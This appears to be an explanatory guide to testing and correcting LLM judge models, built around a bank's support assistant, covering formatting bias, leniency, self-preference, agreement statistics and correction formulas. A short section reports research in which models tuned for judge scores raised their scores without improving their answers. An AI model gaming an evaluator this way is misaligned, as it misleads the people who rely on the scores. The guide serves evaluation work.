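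| Rater | Preference score, all pairs in both orders | Share choosing Markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | not measured | 57% |

Soumik concludes that the four judges with the highest figures are biased. That is plausible, but the human check is weak evidence for it. Only two people took part, one of whom had designed the study, and they agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

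A judge's 97% preference for Markdown also can't be compared directly with a human preference of 57%. If 57% of readers would prefer the Markdown version of every answer, a judge that tried to predict the majority's choice would correctly pick Markdown every time. The judge's stronger preference can still distort an evaluation, because it turns a small advantage in layout into an almost certain win, which may outweigh a real difference in accuracy.

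The preference also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time for mathematics but showed no preference in creative writing. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may actually help readers of technical answers.

If the bank's app displays Markdown as stray asterisks, the formatted reply is worse for customers. The simplest fix is to strip the formatting from both replies before judging their content and to score the layout separately. Asking the judges to reason first also reduced the preference, but only from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

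Asking the judge to reason first still looks like a sensible default. It didn't lower any judge's accuracy on MT-Bench or LLMBar, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. Soumik also tried a prompt that combined reasoning, a five-part rubric and both orders of presentation. On MT-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human raters from 58% to 69.5%, but made no clear difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. He ran these tests in 2025, so a bank using a newer judge will probably get different results.

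### Leniency towards wrong answers

A lenient judge is especially dangerous for a company whose assistant is usually right, because the judge can pass nearly every answer and still look accurate. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, based mainly at the National University of Singapore, measured this in *Beyond Consensus* (2025). They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

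Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would have a net detection rate of 0.21. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was incorrect, it would still be right 90.7% of the time. A judge that passed everything would be right more often, 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of errors of any judge, 53.5%, but also passed the smallest share of correct feedback, 83.8%. A bank that tells its judge to be stricter may likewise catch more wrong dates but reject more good replies, so it needs to measure both.

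A majority vote among the 14 judges didn't help, catching only 19.2% of the errors. Jain and colleagues did better with a veto, which failed any feedback that at least four judges rejected. The veto caught 30.9% of the errors and still passed 95.5% of the correct feedback. They used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so another task may need a different threshold.

The veto was much better at estimating an overall pass rate than at finding individual errors. If 7.5% of the feedback were wrong, it would give a pass rate of 93.5%, when the true rate was 92.5%. The estimate is close because the veto wrongly rejects nearly as much feedback as it wrongly passes. But it would miss more than two thirds of the errors, so a bank couldn't use it to stop wrong replies from reaching customers.

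Some newer judges are much less lenient, at least on certain tasks. In *CXBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 89% of the records that broke the required procedure. On JudgeBench, where the judge chooses the correct answer from a pair, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 matched the reference label 96% of the time. GPT-4o, one of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges, did so 67% of the time. But choosing the right answer from a pair is easier than rejecting a wrong answer that appears alone, because the judge can compare the two. A judge that does well on pairs may still be lenient when it scores answers one at a time.

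The bank can measure a judge's leniency by planting errors, as it would to test its staff. It could take 50 correct replies, change the delivery date in each and count how many the judge marks as wrong. If the judge catches 40, its specificity on this kind of error is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. The planted errors should include subtle ones, such as promising a delivery date that the courier only estimated, because a judge that catches every wrong date may still miss those.

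The bank's judge prompt already contains what are probably the two most useful remedies, the tracking record and specific reasons to fail a reply.

### Favouring related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own model's answers higher than they deserve. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues' *Skewed Score* (2025) cites Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) as evidence for it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

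A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's own output or on that of a closely related model, a bias researchers call preference leakage. This could affect many companies, since developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found a broader version in search engines, where judge models were biased towards ranking systems built on language models.

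*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) found no such bias. The study used two Claude models as its main judges while testing Claude and its competitors. To check for favouritism, the researchers had four judge models from other developers label a sample of the same messages. The original labels were more lenient than those of at least three of these four judges on one of 52 messages from Claude models and six of 128 from other models.

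This result rules out only strong favouritism. Wu and colleagues calculated that their test could reliably detect a bias only if the judges had been lenient on at least about 19% of the Claude messages. The judges also sorted messages into categories such as "complies" or "challenges", which leaves less room for taste than scoring quality does. The result is encouraging for the use of judges with narrow, well-defined criteria, but it doesn't contradict the earlier findings on open-ended quality.

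A bank comparing assistants built on Claude and GPT could use a judge from a third developer. This precaution is easy but incomplete, because the third model may have been trained on output from Claude or GPT.

A judge may give its own model a high score because that model wrote better answers, so the bank has to compare the judge's scores with human ones to check for self-preference. In this invented example, staff and a judge both score two versions of the assistant from 1 to 10, and the new version runs on a model from the judge's own family.

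| | Old version | New version | New version's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff average | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Judge average | 6.5 | 7.8 | 1.3 |

The judge scores both versions higher than staff do, by 0.5 points for the old one and 1.3 for the new one. The new version's lead is therefore 0.8 points larger in the judge's scores than in the staff's. The difference could be due to self-preference, chance, or the new version writing longer replies, which the judge may score higher.

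### Separating the grader from the answer

Dubois and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, offer a statistical model for distinguishing between these explanations. It estimates how much of a score comes from the grader and how much from the answer. For the bank's example, it would look like this:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × version + β₃ × grader × version

Here "grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for staff, and "version" is +1 for the new assistant and −1 for the old one. Each β has a plain meaning:

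- β₀ is the average level of the scores.
- β₁ is how generous the judge is in general. A positive value means it scores higher than staff, and a negative one means it is stricter.
- β₂ is how much better the new version is, averaged over both graders.
- β₃ is how much the judge favours the new version beyond any favour that staff show it. This is where self-preference would appear.

The result, φ, is a position on a continuous scale of quality that nobody observes directly. The statistical model divides the scale at estimated cutpoints into scores from 1 to 10. If c₃ is the cutpoint between 3 and 4, the log-odds of a score of 3 or lower are c₃ − φ. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the method doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

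The bank can check whether length explains the extra 0.8 points by adding each reply's length to the formula and letting its effect differ between the judge and staff. If β₃ then shrinks to nearly zero, the judge was probably rewarding length rather than favoring its own family. This works only if some of the old version's replies are long and some of the new version's are short. If every new reply is longer than every old one, the bank can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

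The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each β. If the 95% range for β₃ lies entirely above zero, the bank has good evidence that the judge favours the new version more than staff do. If the range includes zero, the bank may need more scores. The bank can also add more graders to the analysis to see which are unusually strict, or add individual questions to see where graders consistently disagree. Cohen's kappa can't distinguish consistent disagreement from random noise.

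Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated scores, in which an imaginary researcher and a judge model each mark 100 answers. Their examples show how to run the analysis but don't measure how biased real judges are. The method also measures the judge against staff, who have biases too. If both reward confident wording equally, β₁ and β₃ will be zero and the analysis won't detect the bias.

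### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026, Google recommended a three-part audit for judge models, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). First, a company should have the judge score the same outputs several times. Large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric. The company should then compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that allows for chance agreement. Finally, it should use at least two different models to judge the same outputs and watch for disagreement. Google also recommends a separate judge for each criterion, so that neat formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

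These checks are reasonable, but a biased judge could pass two of the three. Qwen 3 8B would do very well on repeated scoring despite its strong preference for answers in one position. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake, as the panel of nine judges sometimes did. The comparison with human experts is by far the most informative check, provided that the sample contains enough bad outputs to reveal leniency. A company should also run the direct tests, since swapping two answers or removing their formatting takes little effort.

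### Higher scores without better answers

All these tests assume that nobody has tuned the assistant to score well with the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to earn high scores from judge models and found that the scores could rise without the answers getting better. In some cases, the models also scored well with a stronger judge and on a public benchmark that used a different judge again, so a second judge isn't a dependable safeguard.

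A bank that never trains a model could have a milder version of the same problem. If its developers rewrite the assistant's instructions 20 times and keep the version the judge scores highest, some of the gain will probably come from the judge's quirks. The bank should set aside some conversations for staff to score and hide the results from the developers until they have chosen a final version. If the judge's scores rise by ten points but the staff's scores don't improve, the bank shouldn't switch to the new version.

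## How to test a judge model against human scores

Swapping answers and planting errors can expose particular faults in a judge model, but the bank also needs to know how often the judge's verdicts on ordinary replies match those of careful people. Those people also disagree with one another, so the bank has to measure how often they do before it can say whether the judge's verdicts differ from theirs unusually often.

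### Collecting the labels

The bank draws a random sample of the replies it wants the judge to score, say 200 about late cards, and splits it into one half for tuning the judge's prompt and one for the test. Replies from the same conversation should go in the same half, or the test set will contain near copies of replies used for tuning.

At least three people then score the test replies without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that with only two scorers, the comparison mostly shows which of them the judge resembles more.

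Raters who see each other's scores will seem more consistent than they are. Three experts rated SummEval, a public set of news summaries, in two rounds. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 once they could see one another's first scores (Narayanan, 2026, *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*). Krippendorff's alpha is related to Cohen's kappa and can handle more than two raters and ordered scores.

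Next, the bank calculates kappa for each pair of people, and then for the judge with each person. Comparing the judge only with the majority vote would make it look better than it is, because a majority is usually more consistent than any one person. If the people agree poorly, the bank should fix the rubric before it tests the judge. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a judge only where human agreement is at least 0.2. That threshold is low, and three people checking a delivery date should agree far more often than it requires.

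The bank should finish tuning the judge before it runs the test. Suppose it tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 100 replies. If their errors are unrelated, the best prompt will score about 87% by luck. On new replies, it would score about 80%. If the judge fails the test and the bank changes the prompt as a result, it has used that test set for tuning and needs a new one.

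### Why raw agreement misleads

Two raters can agree on 90% of replies and still fail to find the bad ones. In this invented example, two pairs of raters each score 100 replies.

| | Both pass | Only one passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater passes 95 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| Each rater passes 50 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |

In the first row, chance alone would produce 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% agreement, so the raters did slightly worse than chance. Each rater failed five replies, and no reply failed with both. They would report the same pass rate, but a bank couldn't use their scores to decide which replies to fix.

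In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students checked whether a model's analyses of human-rights cases included four required steps. On average, two students agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14. Raina and colleagues call the low value a known artefact of labels that are nearly all the same. That explains the low kappa, but the students still mostly disagreed about which steps were missing.

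Agreement and kappa can differ because of how ties are counted, as well as because kappa corrects for chance. Norman and colleagues found that their 21 judges matched human choices on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, with kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They treat the whole gap as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. But their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, and the kappa apparently includes them. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so much of the gap probably comes from how the judges handled ties. A bank that reports both figures should calculate them on the same replies.

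A good result on a public benchmark is also weak evidence of how a judge will do elsewhere. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but the 20th-highest on JudgeBench.

Kappa is imprecise in small samples. An approximate 95% margin, for observed agreement p, chance agreement pₑ and n answers, is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) / (1 − pₑ)

If a judge agrees with staff on 85 of 100 replies, and chance would produce 65% agreement, kappa is 0.57, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.77. The estimate of the share of bad replies the judge catches may be even less precise. If only five of the 100 are bad and the judge catches four, the Wilson interval runs from 38% to 96%. The bank can add replies it suspects are bad, but it should report them separately, because they change the mix of labels and therefore kappa.

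### A judge that came close to human agreement

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants flatter users, present themselves as human or encourage emotional dependence. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each reply broke a given rule. To check its judgements, six recruited annotators worked in pairs, and each pair labelled 30 replies.

The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), almost as often as they agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76). Its kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86. With 90 replies, the margin of error on the human figure alone is more than six percentage points, so the judge could be noticeably worse than a person, or a little better.

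A second check on 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, was less favourable. The annotators' kappa was 0.73 and the judge's was 0.65. Results varied widely between rules.

| Rule | Agreement between people | Claude Opus 4.6 with people | GPT-5.4 with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invented personal details | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| No hooks to prolong the chat | 95% | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| No flattery | 90% | 70% | 65% |
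| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 71.7% |

The figures for individual rules are rough because each rule had so few replies. Even so, the judge seems ready to replace a person at spotting invented details but not at spotting flattery, a difference that is not visible in the overall figure of 82%. A bank should likewise test its judge separately on dates, replacement cards and tone.

GPT-5.4 probably did worse partly because of the prompt. Huang, Zhu and colleagues had revised the wording of the rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading, and another model may apply the same wording differently. A test result therefore applies to one model with one prompt, and the bank has to repeat the test if it replaces either.

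The study also shows that a judge can be good enough for comparing assistants but not for checking whether one meets a fixed limit. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the assistants in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96, so any of the three could have picked the better of two clearly different assistants. But GPT-5.4 reported violation rates up to 12.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 did. A company that had promised a violation rate below 30% could have passed or failed depending on which judge it used.

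### The Alternative Annotator Test

Comparing two kappas by eye leaves open how close is close enough. The Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, gives a yes-or-no answer by checking whether the judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. Calderon and colleagues set it out as follows:

1. At least three people label the same answers. Between 50 and 100 answers are usually enough.
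2. The tester sets one person's labels aside. For each answer, the tester works out what share of the remaining people that person agrees with, and what share the judge agrees with.
3. The tester counts how often the judge does at least as well as the person (ρ_judge) and how often the person does at least as well as the judge (ρ_person). A tie counts for both.
4. A one-sided t-test checks whether ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper and faster.
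5. The tester repeats this for each of the other people and applies a correction for running several tests at once.
6. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

In an invented example, three support agents and a judge score 100 replies. On 12 replies the first agent matches her two colleagues better than the judge does, on eight the judge matches them better, and on 80 they tie. So ρ_judge is 0.88, ρ_person is 0.92, and the judge is four percentage points behind. The result depends heavily on the allowance:

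| ε | Suggested for | p-value | Against this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Experts | 0.0003 | Succeeds |
| 0.15 | Skilled raters | 0.008 | Succeeds |
| 0.10 | Crowdworkers | 0.09 | Fails |

With three raters, the correction requires p-values below a limit of between 0.009 and 0.027, depending on how the other comparisons turn out.

The suggested allowances are largest for experts, because their time is the most expensive, so a judge gets the most leeway when it replaces the best raters. With an allowance of 0.20, a judge can pass even if it does worse than a bank's specialist considerably more often than it does better. Calderon and colleagues accept any value the tester can justify, for example by how serious mistakes would be, but the choice can decide the outcome. In their experiments, nearly every model failed on every dataset with an allowance below 0.05, and nearly every model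 passed with one above 0.30. The bank should choose its allowance before it sees any results.

A more serious weakness is that the basic test can pass a worthless judge when most answers are good. Suppose five of 100 replies are bad and all three agents fail those five. Each agent also wrongly fails three good replies, different ones in each case. A judge that marks every reply as good does worse than each agent on the five bad replies but better on the three that the agent got wrong. It is only two percentage points behind each agent, so it passes the test even with an allowance of 0.10. A bank with a good assistant would need the modified version that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels.

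The test was tried on ten datasets with six models from 2024 or earlier. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed, though sometimes only with a particular kind of prompt. None passed on SummEval until the prompt included four scored examples, and none passed on MT-Bench at all. Results also differed between criteria within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested could replace a rater for questions about colour but did poorly on those about shape.

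The alt-test can also help a company whose rubric belongs to one expert. The company treats the expert's labels as correct, recruits a few less specialised raters, and checks whether the judge matches the expert better than those raters do. At the bank, this would show whether the judge is a better stand-in for the lawyer than a support agent.

### A version for mixed groups of raters

Many companies can't get the same three people to score every reply. AltRA-Test, published in November 2026 by the alt-test's three developers and others, is designed for these cases. It needs at least three human labels per answer, but it doesn't matter who supplied them.

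A program draws a random sample of the answers, with repeats allowed, picks three human labels for each, and calculates how well the labels agree. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's label and recalculates the agreement. It repeats the whole process with many random samples. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if the human labels have an agreement of 0.70, disagreement is 0.30 and may rise to 0.33, which means agreement may fall to 0.67. The judge passes if the increase stays within the limit in at least about 95% of the samples.

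Because this test corrects for chance, it rejects the worthless judge from the earlier example. The three agents' labels have an agreement of about 0.59. Replacing one label per reply with an automatic pass would lower that to about 0.27, a drop of about 0.32, and the test allows a drop of at most 0.04.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 judge models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% with the best of five prompting techniques for each judge. Some of that gain may be luck, so a company that picks the best of five prompts should confirm the result on new replies. Judges that passed with 300 answers often passed with about 100 too. The dataset affected the results more than any other factor, so a company has good reason to run the test on its own task.

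### Judge's Verdict

Another approach is to check whether the judge's kappa falls within the human range. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 54 models. Three annotators scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a correct answer. NVIDIA, where the researchers work, selected the annotators through an internal programme from a pool of North American professionals. The annotators had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks to continue.

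A judge first needs a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, which 36 of the 54 models reached. A high correlation isn't enough, because constant errors don't affect it. A judge that scored every answer 0.3 points too low could have a correlation of 0.95 and still rarely give the right score.

The second step expresses the judge's average kappa with the annotators as a distance from the annotators' average kappa with each other:

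z = (κ_judge − mean κ_human) / standard deviation of κ_human

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. They found 23 human-like models and four super-consistent ones.

The human range is the weak part of this test. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three kappas. If those happen to be similar, the range is very narrow and a good judge can fall outside it. If one annotator is careless, the range widens and a poor judge can pass. The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. One model has a kappa of 0.780 and a z of −0.04, which implies a human average of about 0.78, but the study reports 0.801.

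The label "super-consistent" is also puzzling. Han and colleagues suggest that it might indicate either better reliability or oversimplified judgement, but a judge that is more accurate than the people should normally agree with each of them more than they agree with one another. For example, if three people are each right 90% of the time on pass-or-fail questions and make unrelated mistakes, any two of them agree 82% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time.

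For a bank, the three kappas between staff and the three between the judge and staff are more informative than z. If the judge's kappas are 0.62, 0.65 and 0.66 and the staff's are 0.63, 0.66 and 0.70, the bank can see that they are similar without calculating z. To decide formally, it can use AltRA-Test.

### Experts and crowdworkers can want different things

All of these tests measure how well a judge model's scores match those of a particular group of people, so the same judge can look excellent or useless depending on the group.

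SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from 100 news articles. The three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary on the same four qualities. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, score all the summaries.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
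| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judge predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the experts did, and both did so very poorly. From the smallest judge to one 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

The crowdworkers' ratings were consistent with one another. Each one's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the others, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other slightly better than the experts did before seeing one another's scores (0.49 against 0.41). But their ratings depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary, so a company choosing between two summarising systems would have learned almost nothing from them.

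Narayanan doesn't claim to know which group was right or why they differed. The experts had a second round and the crowdworkers didn't, so the procedure may have mattered as well as the people. The result also comes from one dataset and one family of judges. Still, it shows that high agreement among staff doesn't prove they are scoring the right thing. A bank could check this by mixing in replies from an old version of the assistant known to be worse. If the staff scores don't distinguish the two versions, a judge that matches those scores won't either.

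A judge can also match human labels without detecting the quality in question. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), scorers that were blind to that quality still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A bank can find its own baseline by measuring how often a simple rule, such as passing every reply that mentions a weekday, agrees with staff. If the judge agrees with staff hardly more often than the rule does, that agreement is weak evidence that the judge detects the quality.

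### When people barely agree

In the human-rights study, the students also rated how thoroughly the model had carried out each legal step, compared with the court's reasoning. The judge models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They agreed with each other more (0.41) than the students did (0.09), and their scores correlated with the students' average at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judge models were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

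The students' disagreement limits how well any judge could have done. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability of one, R₁:

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

A perfect judge can be expected to reach a correlation of at most the square root of Rₖ. Using the students' agreement of 0.09 as R₁ gives an Rₖ of 0.23 for three raters, so the maximum is about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks considerably better against 0.48 than against 1, while Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is poor against either. The 0.48 is a rough estimate from a study of only 22 cases.

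The judges' agreement with each other is also less impressive than it first appears, since for conciseness it was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11. In the most important comparison, the students and all three judges gave the highest average scores to the analyses written with an expert's instructions and the lowest to those written without any. This could be partly luck, since there were only three prompts to rank, but it suggests that average scores can be usable even when agreement on single answers is weak.

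When people agree closely with each other, human disagreement can't explain a judge's poor match with their scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small open models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two people was 0.97, but the judges' correlations with the human average were only 0.28 and 0.34. One judge scored the answers 23 points too high on average, even though it gave the same score three times in a row on 97% of them.

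Another option is to keep only the cases on which people agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE*, a test of whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Among judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence, agreement between researchers from different pairs rose from 53% before discussion to 68% after it. The team compared researchers across pairs so that agreement couldn't rise simply because two partners had compromised with each other. Some of the original disagreements came from a researcher misreading a proposal.

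The team then kept only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On these 92 pairs, the team estimated human agreement at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The margin of error for each model is about ten points, so their ranking is unreliable, and almost none did clearly better than guessing.

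Filtering makes the labels more trustworthy but the test less representative. The 92 pairs are the clearer cases, so vague labels can't explain a model's failure on them. A model that passes might still do badly on the close decisions that researchers find difficult. If a bank drops every reply whose tone its staff disagree about, it should report how many it dropped and avoid using the judge on similar replies.

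### When the judge may be right

Every agreement statistic counts a disagreement against the judge model, even when the human scorers are wrong. For example, if all three support agents pass a confident reply that gives the wrong date and the judge fails it, the judge's correct score is counted as an error.

The bank can find out which verdict was right by giving the disputed replies to someone with better evidence, such as a specialist who opens the tracking records. The specialist shouldn't know which verdict came from the judge model, because a company that wants to automate its scoring has a reason to favor the model's verdict.

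Suppose staff and the judge disagree on 15 of 100 replies, and the specialist sides with the judge on six. The judge's accuracy appears to rise from 85% to 91%, and the staff's is 94%. But rechecking only the disagreements can never lower the judge's score, so the specialist should also check some of the 85 replies on which they agreed. If two of 20 are wrong, staff and the judge were probably both wrong on about eight or nine of the 85, and the judge's accuracy is closer to 82% or 83%.

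A specialist can settle a dispute about facts by checking the tracking record, but a specialist's ruling on tone is just one more opinion. If customers' opinions are what matter, the bank could ask some customers whether the disputed replies sound cold, then compare the judge's and the staff's scores with the customers' answers.

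## How to correct a judge model's scores with staff labels

Once the bank knows how often its judge model makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate what share of all the answers staff would have passed. The individual verdicts remain uncorrected, so the judge will still pass some answers with the wrong date, and the bank won't know which ones. The methods below also treat staff labels as correct, so any staff mistakes remain in the result.

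### The correction formula

Every answer that the judge passes is either a good one that it recognised or a bad one that it missed. If t is the true share of good answers:

judge's pass rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives the corrected pass rate:

t = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The divisor is the net detection rate. Suppose the judge has the error rates from the earlier 100-answer table, a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.60, and passes 800 of 1,000 new replies. The corrected pass rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.533, or 75%. At that rate, the judge would pass 700 of the 750 good replies and 100 of the 250 bad ones, which gives the 800 passes observed.

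Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models and shows that a raw judge score is too high when few answers are good and too low when nearly all are. For the bank's judge, the score changes from too high to too low at a true pass rate of about 86%. If the assistant's true pass rate rose from 50% to 95%, the judge's pass rate would rise only from 67% to 91%.

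The formula sometimes gives an impossible pass rate. A judge with a specificity of 0.60 should pass at least 40% of any batch, so if it passes only 35%, the corrected pass rate is negative. Lee and colleagues replace such values with zero. A small shortfall may be due to chance, but a large one suggests that the judge's error rates have changed, so the bank should measure them again.

### Why the margin of error grows

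The bank doesn't know its judge's error rates exactly, because it estimates them from a limited number of staff labels. Suppose staff label 200 other replies, drawn at random, and pass 150 of them. The judge scores the same 200 and shows the error rates above. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance of the corrected pass rate as:

[ P(1 − P)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

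P is the judge's pass rate on n replies (here n = 1,000). Sp and Se are the judge's specificity and sensitivity. Staff failed m₀ replies and passed m₁ (here 50 and 150). The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, its specificity and its sensitivity.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or 9.7 percentage points. If the bank ignored the uncertainty in the error rates, it would report a margin of only 4.6 points. Having the judge score more replies shrinks only the first term of the variance, so even a million verdicts would leave a margin of about 8.5 points. A weak judge widens the margin, because the variance formula divides by the square of the net detection rate.

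Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that includes small adjustments for limited samples. For the bank, it runs from 65% to 85%. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 judge verdicts and 200 labels. The corrected interval contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time, as it should. The interval around the raw judge score almost never did, except at a few pass rates where the judge's two kinds of mistake canceled out.

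They also suggest choosing how many passed and failed replies to include among the labels. With 76 failed replies and 124 passed ones, the bank's margin would narrow slightly, to about 9.3 points. But the labeled replies would no longer be a random sample, so the bank couldn't use their labels directly in the method described next.

### Prediction-powered inference

The bank would get a smaller margin of error, six points instead of ten, if it ignored the judge and reported the pass rate among the 200 staff labels. The correction formula uses those labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, although they also measure the assistant's performance directly. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them for both purposes.

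In this invented example, the bank proceeds as follows:

1. Staff score 200 randomly drawn replies and pass 75%.
2. The judge scores the same 200 replies and passes 82%.
3. The judge scores 1,000 other replies and passes 80%.
4. The judge's pass rate is two points higher on the staff's replies than on the larger sample, so the staff probably drew slightly too many good replies.
5. The bank lowers the staff's pass rate by a fraction of those two points.

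The fraction is called λ:

t = staff's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the 1,000 − judge's pass rate on the 200)

With a λ of 0.52, the result is 75% + 0.52 × (80% − 82%), or about 74%. The judge's leniency doesn't distort this estimate, because it raises both of the judge's pass rates by about the same amount. Statisticians call the judge's verdict a control variate, which is a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the one of interest and is cheap enough to measure on a much larger sample.

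The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the staff's:

λ = covariance of staff and judge verdicts / [variance of judge verdicts × (1 + labelled replies / other replies)]

For the bank's judge, λ is 0.10 / (0.16 × 1.2), or 0.52. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the staff's, λ would be about zero and the bank would report the staff's pass rate. The original version of the method always sets λ to 1.

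The next table compares the methods when the true pass rate is 75%, staff label 200 replies and the judge scores 1,000 others.

| Method | Centre of the estimates | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 80% | 2.5 points |
| Correction formula | 75% | 9.7 points |
| Staff labels alone | 75% | 6.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 75% | 5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.52 | 75% | 5.1 points |

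The raw judge score's typical range of 77.5% to 82.5% doesn't include the true pass rate, even though the score looks the most precise. With the best λ, the judge's 1,000 verdicts narrow the margin about as much as 77 more staff labels would.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large random samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect. They also tested both methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treated 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with prediction-powered inference at the best λ and 76 to 96 points wide with the correction formula.

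That test doesn't show that the judges were worth adding. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, but by the standard formula, those labels alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points. The judges added little because they were weak, with net detection rates between 0.14 and 0.46.

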